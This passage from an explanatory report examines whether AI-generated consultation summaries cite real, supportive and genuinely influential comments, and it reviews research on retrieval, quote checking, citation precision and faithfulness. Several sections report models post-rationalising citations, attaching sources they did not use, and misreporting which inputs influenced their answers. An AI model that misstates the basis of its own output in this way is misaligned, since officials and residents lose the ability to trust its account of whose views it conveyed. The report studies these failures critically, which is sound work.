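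The software uses retrieval-augmented generation. It converts the question and every passage in the collection into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and retrieves the passages closest to the question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages. According to the code's README, *FoRAGE (FOra Retrieval-Augmented GEneration)*, people without access to an OpenAI model can still run the search without the analysis.

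Suppose a council officer asks "What do people say about evening buses?" and the software retrieves the top two passages, one from A and one from B. C's passage ranked third, so the model never receives it and C can't have influenced the answer. Removing C's passage from the collection would leave the same two at the top. This is one of the few cases in which someone can show that a participant's words made no difference to a text, but they need the search log to do so. The lack of a citation to C isn't enough, because the model might also fail to cite B, whose passage it did receive and may have used.

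The limitation is that C had no influence on this answer only. With a slightly different question, C might come first.

Retrieval works best when the answer lies in a few passages. *From Local to Global* (2024) argues that it doesn't support questions that require understanding the whole dataset, because the model receives only a subset of records, each chosen individually for its relevance to the question. If the officer asks "What worries people most?", the search favours passages that explicitly discuss worries. It could easily miss a hundred complaints about parking that don't use such language, even if every citation in the answer is correct.

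In *Forage*, Schroeder, Beeferman and colleagues (2025) gave the tool to journalists at the American broadcaster NPR and to city staff in Durham, North Carolina. Both groups could use it to find a particular remark or to draw together what people had said across conversations, and they tended to do the latter. They valued finding material quickly but had some trouble working out how to phrase their questions. This early study examined how people use the tool but did not test its answers, and Schroeder and colleagues say a systematic evaluation of its performance is urgently needed.

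### Matching a finished sentence to similar comments

The same kind of search can run after the writing. A tool takes a finished sentence, converts it and all the comments into embeddings, and links the sentence to whichever comments are closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If *s* is the list of numbers for the sentence and *c* the list for a comment, then

similarity = (*s* · *c*) / (|*s*| |*c*|)

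The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for their lengths. Two texts with nearly the same meaning usually score close to 1. The designer sets a minimum score or takes the three highest.

Adding links after a report is written takes little computation and works on any report, including one a civil servant wrote years ago. It can also link one sentence to several people, as Talk to the City does with a merged claim. For "Residents want later buses", the scores might be 0.84 for B, 0.81 for C and 0.78 for A, and the tool could show all three.

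But the score depends only on the two texts, not on how anyone wrote the sentence. It would be the same if the comment and the sentence changed places, whereas influence runs in one direction. If the model had written the sentence from A's comment alone, B would still score highest. If a seventh resident had emailed "Please run later buses" the day after the council finished its report, that message would probably score highest of all, and the tool would offer it as a source even though it didn't exist when the model wrote the sentence.

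Restricting the search to comments that the model received would rule out the late email. It wouldn't help to choose between A, B and C, because the model received all three and they say much the same thing. This is common in consultations, where hundreds of people may make the same request in similar words.

Similarity search can also miss a comment that influenced the summary. Suppose the model combined A's late shift with E's worry about parking and wrote "Some residents fear that the town centre will become harder to reach". The sentence mentions neither buses nor parking, so a general comment such as "the centre is hard to get to" could easily score higher than both. Embeddings can also put a statement close to its opposite, because "the last bus should leave later" and "the last bus should not leave later" share a subject and nearly all their words. A second check, in which a model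 or a person reads each pair, can catch the opposites but can't recover A and E, because the search didn't return them.

Designers who use this method could avoid most of the confusion by labelling the links "similar comments" instead of "sources".

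## Whether the quote is real and supports the sentence

A reader doesn't need to know how the model wrote the report to check whether a quote is real and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Few studies measure either in public consultations, so most of the figures below come from web search, medicine, law and customer service.

### What a text search can catch

Suppose the council's report on the high street had quoted residents and made a different mistake each time.

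| Error | Example | Does a text search catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quote | "The buses are a disgrace", which nobody wrote | Yes |
| Altered quote | "The last bus should leave later", from a comment that says "should not" | Yes |
| Wrong speaker | B's "later buses please" under A's name | Yes, if it searches only A's comment |
| Words out of context | "I'd oppose the closure", from E's "I'd oppose the closure if it took away the disabled bays" | No |
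| Real quote that doesn't support the sentence | D's complaint about deliveries, linked from "Most residents oppose the closure" | No |

If a summary attributes B's words to A, a search of the whole record will find the quote and accept it, so the software has to search only the comment of the person named. With a transcript, this check also depends on the speaker labels being right. If the transcription software credited B's remark to A, the quote will match A's part of the transcript even though B said it.

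The search should ignore harmless differences such as double spaces. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on language models and Canadian law, counts a quote as verbatim if it matches apart from spacing. Its looser category, "grounded", also includes quotes with changed formatting or a gap in the middle, as long as a checker can trace them to the statute. In a consultation, gaps are worth checking because the missing words may be conditions the participant set.

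Accepting near matches is riskier, because a small change can reverse a quote's meaning. Removing "not" and a space from "The last bus should not leave later" changes only four of its 35 characters. A search loose enough to allow a few spelling corrections could easily accept the reversed quote. It is safer to accept exact matches automatically and have a person check the rest.

Some models misquote much more often than others. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* compared human researchers' analyses of qualitative data with Microsoft Copilot's. The researchers' quotes were typically correct, but over half of Copilot's were either modified, with some words changed but the message intact, or fabricated, with all or part of the quote missing from the data.

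Newer models do much better, at least in medicine. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often nine models supported their clinical claims with verbatim quotes. GPT-5.4 gave an exact quote for 98.5 per cent of its claims and Claude Opus 5 for 98.3 per cent, while the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave one for 63.2 per cent. These figures include quotes placed a little way from the claim. In a report with 2,000 claims, GPT-5.4's rate would still leave about 30 without an exact quote, so the search is worth running.

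The wording of the prompt also matters. For *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, researchers tested a prompt on 20 online comments about cancer drug trials. It asked for "key quotes or phrases", which allowed paraphrases that were hard to verify, so they changed it to require verbatim quotes.

Models also need the original text. Both models in *GRACE* produced far more untraceable quotes when they had to answer without the statute. A consultation tool could have the same problem if it asks for quotes at a late step, when the model has only claims or summaries.

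### An exact quote of somebody else's opinion

Talk to the City took a quote out of context when the AI Objectives Institute tested it on essays about AI. The quote came from an essay in which Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, listed other people's opinions in order to address them. One was that people shouldn't avoid research on AI capabilities (work that makes AI more powerful), because "it's so helpful for learning on the path to working on alignment" (work on making AI systems do what people intend).

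The model turned that line into the claim "Working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning and contributing to AI alignment" and attributed it to Grace. When the tool later looked for cruxes, it used this claim to put her in the "disagree" group for one of them.

This quote would have passed a text search, because the words are in Grace's essay. The claim would have been inaccurate even if she had held the opinion, because it changed "so helpful for learning" to "crucial".

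The way the institute prepared the essays may have contributed. According to *Finding cruxes in T3C*, it cut them into blocks of a few thousand letters and sent each block to the model separately. If the sentence introducing the list fell in an earlier block, the model had little chance of identifying whose opinions these were. The institute says such cases are tough but that its tool needs to handle them.

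People who answer consultations often restate a view to reject it. D might write, "The council thinks the vans can just come at night. They can't." The words "the vans can just come at night" are an exact quote from D, but they state the opposite of D's opinion. Sarcasm causes similar problems. A link to the whole comment would let a reader notice if a summary had mistaken the quoted words for the writer's own view.

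### What the interviewees in Michigan corrected

The person who spoke is usually best placed to spot this kind of error. For Heal Michigan, the institute asked all 12 interviewees to review the claims that the model had extracted from their interviews, 529 in total. Turan and McKenzie report what they flagged:

| Reason for the flag | Claims | Share of all claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate summary | 7 | 1.3% | Corrected |
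| Accurate, but under the wrong topic | 4 | 0.8% | Corrected |
| Duplicates and other requests for removal | 15 | 2.8% | Removed |
| Total | 26 | 4.9% | |

The institute calls 4.91 per cent the error rate and 2.84 per cent the "revised error rate". The second figure is the share of claims that the institute removed, 15 in all, not the share of errors left in the finished report. The first figure overstates how often the model misunderstood people, because it counts duplicates, which can be accurate. The interviewees judged seven claims to be faulty summaries.

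The count of seven inaccuracies may be too low. Six of the 12 interviewees flagged nothing, while two others accounted for 14 of the 26 flags and six of the seven inaccuracies. The model may have summarised those two interviews worse than the rest, or those two people may have read more carefully. If every interview had contained inaccuracies at the same rate as those two, there would have been about 20.

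A claim can also report correctly what an interviewee said but use a word that the interviewee objects to, even if an outsider would accept it. The AI Objectives Institute lists the word "convict" in this report as an example of model-written language that went against the community's norms.

This was a good check for a small project, with an average of 44 claims per person. In a consultation with thousands of participants, many won't reply, so organisers would probably have to check a random sample. If they find an error rate *p* in *n* claims, an approximate 95 per cent range for the true rate is

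*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 10 of 200 checked claims contain errors, the true error rate is probably between about 2 and 8 per cent. This estimate is precise enough to tell a good report from a bad one, but not to compare two good tools.

### Precision and recall

The Michigan check covered claims. Two measures from research on AI search engines apply to links. *Citation precision* is the share of links that support their sentence. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their links fully support. A longer version of the council's report might score like this:

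| Sentence | Links | Links that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Residents want later buses" | A, B, C | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| "One resident worries about disabled parking" | E | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| "One resident opposes the closure because of deliveries" | D, B | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| "Most residents oppose the closure" | D | 0 of 1 | No |
| "Residents are proud of the high street" | None | None | No |

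Five of the seven links support their sentence, so precision is 5/7, or 71 per cent. Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

The table counts A, B and C because their comments together support the sentence, although no single comment shows that "residents", in the plural, want later buses. If each link had to support the whole sentence by itself, those three would fail and precision would fall to 2/7, or 29 per cent.

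A tool maker who publishes only precision can make a report look better than it is. A tool that linked the sentence about disabled parking and left the other four without links would score 100 per cent for precision and 20 per cent for recall. Neither score measures coverage, since a report with perfect scores on both could omit everything D said.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found that, on average, 51.5 per cent of the sentences written by AI search engines of the time were fully supported by the links beside them (recall), and 74.5 per cent of the links supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

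### Recent results from web search

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as "deep research" agents, which search the web many times and then write a report with links. The models answered 130 research questions. Software then paired each sentence with its links and checked whether each linked page opened, was on the same topic and supported the specific facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgements, and the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its factual judgements by hand to calibrate it.

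For the leading commercial models, more than 94 per cent of links opened and more than 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in only 39 to 77 per cent of cases. For GPT-5.4, 94 per cent of links were relevant and 48 per cent were factually supported. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily trust the report too much.

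The factual scores may be somewhat too low. When a link came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to any earlier sentences that had no link, though the link may have belonged only to the last one. The judge also failed any fact it was uncertain about.

Accuracy fell as the models were allowed to search more. When the limit on an agent's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score dropped from 79 to 17 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58 per cent, while relevance stayed above 92 per cent for both. Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. If so, a tool that writes an overview from hundreds of comments at once is more likely to make this mistake than one that extracts claims from each comment separately, though their experiment covered only web search.

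Such results are hard to compare because some reports count individual statements and others count whole responses. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which sources failed to support about 30 per cent of the statements by GPT-4o with web search. Across seven models, 50 to 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported. One unsupported statement is enough to fail a response, so counting responses can give a much higher failure rate than counting statements. If each statement had a 70 per cent chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

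Other experiments give better results. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated how well the linked sources supported the text, and the average scores across three datasets were high. Links added after the text was finished scored best. This is expected because that method searches for passages that agree with a finished sentence.

Of Onweller and colleagues' three checks, the factual check is the most useful for a consultation, and the models did worst on it. Checking whether links open and whether sources are relevant is of little use here. Links to stored comments should always open, and when hundreds of people write about one street, nearly every comment is relevant to nearly every sentence about it.

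### Can software check for support?

Checking thousands of links by hand takes a long time, so tool makers often have a model do it. In Jigsaw's newer process, for example, the model checks its own work. Jigsaw says organisers can skip this step to save time in testing but should keep it for real reports.

Checkers often mistake a shared topic for support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on deliberately corrupted legal citations. The models caught nearly all the citations to the wrong case. When the citation led to the right case but the wrong passage, they caught 37 to 61 per cent of the hardest examples in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in legal briefs. The models that caught more errors also raised more false alarms. In a consultation summary, the equivalent would be a link to the wrong passage in the right person's interview, or a claim that someone wants later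 buses linked to a comment that mentions buses but doesn't ask for later ones.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight model judges using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses supported links or accepts unsupported ones. Scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to show that any judge was better than the others, so paying for the most expensive model may not help much. The test was deliberately hard, with only 18 per cent of its links supporting the facts, so a judge would probably score higher on an ordinary report.

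Scoring programs that need less computing power can work well on one kind of text and fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight of them with human judgements of support. Some scorers measured overlap in words or meaning, and others were models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. The paper measured how often each scorer rated a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, so a result of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

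| Scorer | Short claims (AttributedQA) | Long answers (LFQA) |
|---|---|---|
| General model trained to judge whether a text follows | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore, which compares words by meaning | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The scorer that did best on short claims was useless on one set of long answers but came first on another, so length alone doesn't explain the failure. MiniCheck was the steadiest, but no scorer stayed close to the best on all four main datasets. On one dataset, none of the eight scorers did much better than chance. A large language model prompted to act as judge avoided the worst failures, but it cost about 100 times as much and could give different answers on different runs.

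An organiser who wants to use automatic scores should therefore have people label a sample of links from the same consultation and check whether the scorer agrees with them. A good result on other data isn't enough: Ding and colleagues found that choosing the scorer for each dataset by its average on the others worked worse than using MiniCheck for all of them.

### When the sentence interprets an opinion

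Opinions are easier to check than facts in one respect, because a person's own comment is about the best evidence there could be of what they want. If the report says that A wants later buses, a reader can check A's comment without consulting the timetable. But the report must keep the attribution. A's comment fully supports "A says the last bus leaves before the hospital shift ends", but it does not fully support the same sentence without "A says", because A could be mistaken about the timetable.

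Opinions are harder to check when the sentence adds a feeling or a reason. *Multimorbidity and AI-enabled health and social care* describes an interview participant who said that nothing could be done about something that had happened, and added, "you can only move forward, can't you?" A model described this as "quiet resignation". An experienced researcher went back to the transcript and decided that the phrase overstated the emotion, so the team rejected it. The quote was real, and readers who saw only the quote might well have accepted the interpretation.

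Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, studied how far people agree about such interpretations. They work for Cresta, a company whose software summarises customers' calls and chats. A summary might include the claim that a customer "chose the plan for specific dentist coverage" when the customer had mentioned a particular dentist and then asked to switch plans, without saying that the dentist was the reason.

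At first, two people labelled claims as factual or not without guidance. Their agreement was only 0.28 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then wrote guidelines for splitting each claim into small parts, distinguishing concrete words such as "plan" from interpretive ones such as "frustrated", and checking the relation between the parts separately. Agreement rose to 0.58.

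It reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed 84 claims on which the labellers still couldn't agree. Of these, 31 were about sentiment and 53 were about how one thing related to another, such as a customer's reason for a choice. One customer was "concerned" because a membership card hadn't arrived, and the labellers disagreed about whether that meant the customer was frustrated.

Officials want to know how strongly people feel and why, so consultation reports are full of sentences like "E opposes the closure because of disabled parking." That sentence gives a position and a reason, and E's comment might establish neither. If two careful checkers disagree about whether a link supports the sentence, a single precision score doesn't show the disagreement. It would be better to also publish the share of links on which the checkers agreed.

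The best model judge in the study, OpenAI's o1, scored an F1 of 0.86 at finding non-factual claims. That is a good result, but it covers only the 410 claims on which people could agree, and the conversations were artificial. The standard was also fairly lenient, because the instructions allowed the model to accept "minimal implicit evidence" for a feeling. That might be enough for a company analysing complaints, but a resident who had only asked a question might not want a report to call them angry.

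Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue that labelling a sentence simply as "supported" conceals too much. They propose telling readers what kind of support it has. Their suggested kinds include quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that rests on an extra assumption. For the high street, these might look as follows:

| Kind of support | Sentence | What a reader should check |
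|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A wrote, "the last bus has gone by then" | The exact words and what surrounds them |
| Paraphrase | A finishes work after the last bus has left | Whether the meaning is the same |
| Deduction | If A is right, the last bus leaves before eleven | Whether it must follow from the comment |
| Extra assumption | A would use a later bus | Whether the assumption is reasonable |
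| Induction, here a generalisation | Residents want later buses | How many people said so, and who they are |

With labels like these, a busy councillor could skip the quotations and spend time on the generalisations. Sarkar and colleagues haven't yet built or tested a full set of labels. They point out that almost any inference rests on some unstated assumption, so the label for unstated assumptions could apply to most of a report. The disagreements at Cresta suggest that people would also find some of the boundaries between labels hard to apply.

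### How many people hold the view?

A quote that is exact, in context and from the right person shows that somebody holds a view, but it can't show that "many" or "most" people do. Three or four quotes feel more persuasive, but a tool that picks the best examples could find four whether the view is held by four people or four thousand.

Such sentences need counts, which models don't always provide. In the comparison with Copilot, the human researchers reported how many participants or documents they had drawn on and quoted a wide range of them. Copilot gave fewer quotes and didn't say how many participants there were.

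Counting statements instead of people can be misleading. Suppose a consultation receives 100 statements from 71 residents, and the tool finds that 50 are about buses, 40 about parking and 30 about deliveries. The shares add up to 120 per cent because 20 statements are about two topics. The percentages in Jigsaw's overviews can total more than 100 for the same reason.

Suppose one campaigner wrote 30 of the 50 statements about buses and 20 other residents wrote one each. Buses account for half the statements but were raised by only 21 of the 71 residents, or 30 per cent. Counting each person once per topic gives the campaigner the same weight as anyone else who raised buses. Percentages of people can also add up to more than 100, since one person can raise several topics.

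Talk to the City charts how many people discussed a topic, but even a correct count of them may not show how many hold a particular view. People who discuss parking include some who want more of it and some who want less. To support "Many residents want more disabled parking", the tool has to count the people who asked for it.

Sorting errors can also distort the count, especially for a rare view. Suppose 50 of 1,000 respondents ask for disabled parking. The model finds 45 of them but wrongly includes 4 per cent of the other 950, or 38 people. The report would put the number of requests at 83 instead of 50. If the quotes shown all came from the 45 genuine requests, checking their links would not reveal the error. Organisers can estimate the size of the error by hand-checking a random sample of the responses the model included and another of those it left out.

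Answers to an open question usually give the minimum number of people who hold a view. If 21 people ask for later buses unprompted, at least 21 want them, and some of the other 50 may agree but have written about something else. "Only 21 residents want later buses" would be wrong, because nobody asked the other 50 whether they want them.

Votes are better evidence because each voter responds to the same statement. In the earlier Sensemaker example, 150 people (91 per cent) agreed that the last bus should leave later, 10 disagreed and 5 passed. These votes support "Most people who voted on this statement agreed with it", but not "Most residents want later buses", since people who care about buses may be more likely to take part. They also don't show how many would still agree if later buses meant higher fares.

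A sentence about a whole population needs evidence from a representative sample. Jigsaw describes We the People as nationally representative research, so its votes could support a statement about Americans in general, within the usual margins of error. Participants in Jigsaw's Bowling Green consultation were volunteers, and even a large group of volunteers can differ from other residents.

The most useful link for a sentence containing "many" or "most" leads to a count or vote table, along with the underlying comments. The report should also identify the people it counted. The council could replace "Residents want later buses" with "Three of the five people who sent comments asked for later buses", and link to all five people's comments.

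## Whether the cited comment shaped the sentence

The council's report includes the sentence "Some worry about disabled parking" [E]. Anyone with access to E's comment can confirm that E wrote about disabled parking, but that doesn't show whether the model wrote the sentence because of E's comment.

Nearly all the experiments on whether a cited source shaped a sentence come from question answering, in which a model answers a factual question from a handful of retrieved passages. They show how citations can go wrong, but their percentages don't apply to consultations.

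### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In a consultation, an organiser can check the tool's logs to see whether the tool gave the comment to the model, and can read the comment to see whether it supports the statement. But the report doesn't show whether the comment affected the statement.

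| Sentence and link | How the sentence arose | Supported? | Shaped by the comment? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some worry about disabled parking" [E] | The model took the point from E | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Some worry about disabled parking" [E] | The model wrote a common objection to street closures, then found E | Yes | No | No |
| "Residents feel ignored by the council" [D] | The model read this into D's complaint about deliveries | No | Yes | No |
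| "Residents want later buses" [D] | The model took the point from A and cited the wrong person | No | No | No |

The first two rows look identical in print, but the second is a case of post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues suspect that, in such cases, models search for a supporting document superficially, for instance by matching words. In their example about the capital of Germany, one document says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that already has the answer might cite that document because it contains the word "Berlin".

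The definition treats causal effect as a matter of yes or no, which is awkward when a comment has only a small effect. For example, the model might have mentioned disabled parking without comment E but taken the phrase "blue badge bays" from it. Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract and suggest two practical tests that any faithful citation should pass. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should write something different or draw on another source. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

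Links that a tool adds after a sentence is written can meet the definition of faithfulness only by luck, even if the model read every comment before writing, because the tool searches for sources using only the finished sentence. Citations that the model makes while writing are more likely to be faithful, so researchers have concentrated on them.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues ran their experiment in 2024 on Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. It has 104 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

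The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, software retrieved five passages and the model wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again to see whether the model would cite the altered passage for that phrase. Adding the phrase to a passage about something else doesn't make that passage a source for the answer, so they took such citations as a sign of post-rationalisation.

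| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Test cases | Share in which the model cited the doctored passage |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

Random passages probably did better because Command R+ first predicts which passages are relevant, and a passage on an unrelated subject would often fail at that stage.

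The original phrase reappeared in only 63 to 70 per cent of the new answers, and the 12 per cent figure (116 of 936 cases) leaves out the answers in which it didn't. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase, so some of these citations may have accompanied the original one instead of replacing it.

Other writers have applied the highest figure far more broadly than the test supports. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites it as a finding that models in "current" systems post-rationalise up to 57 per cent of citations. The figure is actually the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation in the worst of three variants, with one model from 2024.

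### The same test with a control

The experiment's results didn't include how often the model would have cited these passages if nobody had planted anything. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with that comparison in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and about 500 questions from each of four collections. The prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop a sentence's original source to cite the doctored passage instead.

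In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available to it.

They define the attributable rate as the part of the effect that the planting caused:

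attributable rate = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | no phrase planted)

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the results were as follows:

| Question collection | Cited after planting | Cited without planting | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% |
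| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% |

The zeros follow from the design. Deleting the planted words restores the original passages, the model's settings made it give the same output for the same input, and Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that it hadn't cited for the sentence in question. For random passages they had to measure the control, because the model might cite a passage swapped in from another question even without the planted words. This model and three others cited a random passage with nothing planted in it in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

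The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these passages because the model cited them, so their high citation rates were not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. Planting slightly reduced citations of these passages anywhere in the answer, from 100 per cent of cases to between 79 and 90 per cent. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence that the phrase came from, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

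This doesn't necessarily undermine the 55 per cent for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted phrase. The fall from 57 to about 14 per cent on the same question collection also doesn't show that models have improved. Khan and Bhuyan used a different and much smaller model, allowed one citation per sentence and scored every answer, including those in which the planted phrase didn't reappear.

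The rate for web pages was far lower than the rates for Wikipedia for every model tested. The researchers can't tell whether the kind of text or the longer answers explain the gap. Consultation comments differ from both web pages and Wikipedia, so their rate could be higher or lower than any of these four rates.

Khan and Bhuyan also looked at whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are versions of the same Qwen model, trained further with a reward for final answers that a checker found correct. None did consistently better than the original. Search-R1 and ReSearch stayed within five percentage points of it, sometimes above and sometimes below. R-Search was slightly worse on all four collections, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 points.

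The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave these models fixed passages, although their makers had trained them to run their own searches. Still, the result makes sense, because a model that answers correctly earns the full reward even if it cites the wrong passage.

### What a moved citation shows

A citation that moves to a planted phrase shows that the model's choice of source is sensitive to wording, but it doesn't directly prove that the original source went unused. Any of three processes would produce the same citation. The model might have taken Ledger's name from the passage about Ledger in both runs, then in the second run cited the passage whose wording was closest to its finished sentence. It might have drawn the name from its training and used neither passage. Or the planted words might have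 prompted the second answer, in which case the citation was faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan raise a related doubt, that citing the cartoon passage could count as following the prompt. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the cartoon passage contained the words of the answer. They haven't checked a sample of cases by hand to see how often this reading fits.

The 86 per cent of citations that did not move are not necessarily faithful either. A model could write every answer from memory and then choose the passage that best supports it, and planting would rarely change which passage it cited. So the 14 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many citations are unfaithful, although Khan and Bhuyan's summary says that roughly one in seven is.

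Looking inside a model gives a different kind of evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), the model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open one. It answered each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. The researchers then copied some of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, from one run into the other. They measured how far this restored the tendency to cite:

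score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the preference, and 0 means they had no effect.

The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question shared a name, such as "Uganda" in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "What is the capital of Uganda?". The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest factors. When the researchers applied a 20 per cent boost to some of the parts of the model that promote citing, it supplied over 90 per cent of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed.

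This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes, so a model could use a document without citing it or cite one without using it. But van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model arrived at its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document at a time.

Another approach is to ask models what they relied on and compare that with what changed their answers. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did this with questions that came with a suggested answer from the user. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion and rarely gave it otherwise. The model had to end by naming what it had relied on, or writing "none". Their main measure is

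balanced accuracy = ½ (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

A model that credits everything, nothing or a random selection scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited at most 31 per cent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent, but also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

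Models may be more likely to credit a retrieved passage than a user's suggestion. When an open model with 8 billion parameters answered science questions accompanied by passages arguing for a wrong answer, it tended to credit the passage even when the passage had made no difference to its answer. A consultation tool that behaved this way would link a sentence to E even if it would have written the same sentence without E.

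Zhou and colleagues then trained this model on examples labelled by whether the information had changed its answer. Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for suggestions, and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 for the science passages. Tool makers could therefore probably get more faithful citations by training for them. However, the method needs questions with short answers so that software can tell whether two answers match, which is much harder with a paragraph about a high street.

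### Stock arguments and real comments

A model has learned from so much writing about street closures that it could probably list the usual objections without reading any comments: shops lose trade, deliveries become harder, disabled people can't park nearby, and traffic moves to the side streets. The same is true of most public questions, from wind farms to school uniforms. The typical sentences in a consultation report could therefore come from the model's prior knowledge instead of the comments.

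Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) worried that a model used to find themes in qualitative data may reproduce patterns from its training instead of relying on the data it has been given. They didn't measure how often this happens.

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, studied a related question, how much of a model's answer goes beyond the text it was given. They gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article with the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic. Software split the answers into single facts and checked whether the supplied text implied each one. About 30 per cent of the content went beyond the supplied text, and for two reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, it was about 45 per cent. The additions became more common towards the end of an answer, so the last sentences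 of a summary may need the closest checking. Instructing models to use only the supplied text helped.

These figures could be too high or too low as a measure of prior knowledge. Content that goes beyond the text may be a new inference from it rather than something the model remembered, and the model may have written a fact about a well-known subject from memory even when the text implies it.

In one part of the experiment, Tao and colleagues addressed the second problem by swapping the names of people and places so that every supplied sentence was false. A model writing mostly from memory would have kept giving the true facts. Instead, the share of content that followed the text fell only slightly for GPT-4o, from 72 to 69 per cent, and from 76 to 65 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The false details could hardly have come from training, so the models were using most of what they had been given.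 This is good evidence against the idea that models ignore their sources and attach links to their own opinions.

The same reasoning applies to a consultation report. "One resident finishes a hospital shift after the last bus has gone" contains details that only a comment could have supplied, so a link from it to A is strong evidence that A's comment shaped the sentence. "Some worry about disabled parking" could have been written without any particular comment. Summarising mostly removes details, so when "I finish at the hospital at eleven" becomes "Residents want later buses", the report loses the words that could have shown where the sentence came from.

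Hundreds of people in a consultation write about the same few subjects, and some happen to use the phrases a model would use, much like the planted phrases. If citations follow wording, as they did in the planting experiments, someone who writes "concerns about disabled access" is more likely to get the link than someone who writes "my mum can't walk from the car park", even though the second comment may have done more to put the point in the report.

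### Does extracting quotes first solve the problem?

If a tool extracts quotes first and gives the model only those quotes to write from, the model can't take a point from a comment that yielded no quote. Extracting from one comment at a time, as Talk to the City does, also largely rules out other participants as the source of an extracted point. A link made this way is much better evidence that the comment shaped the sentence than a link that a search attaches afterwards.

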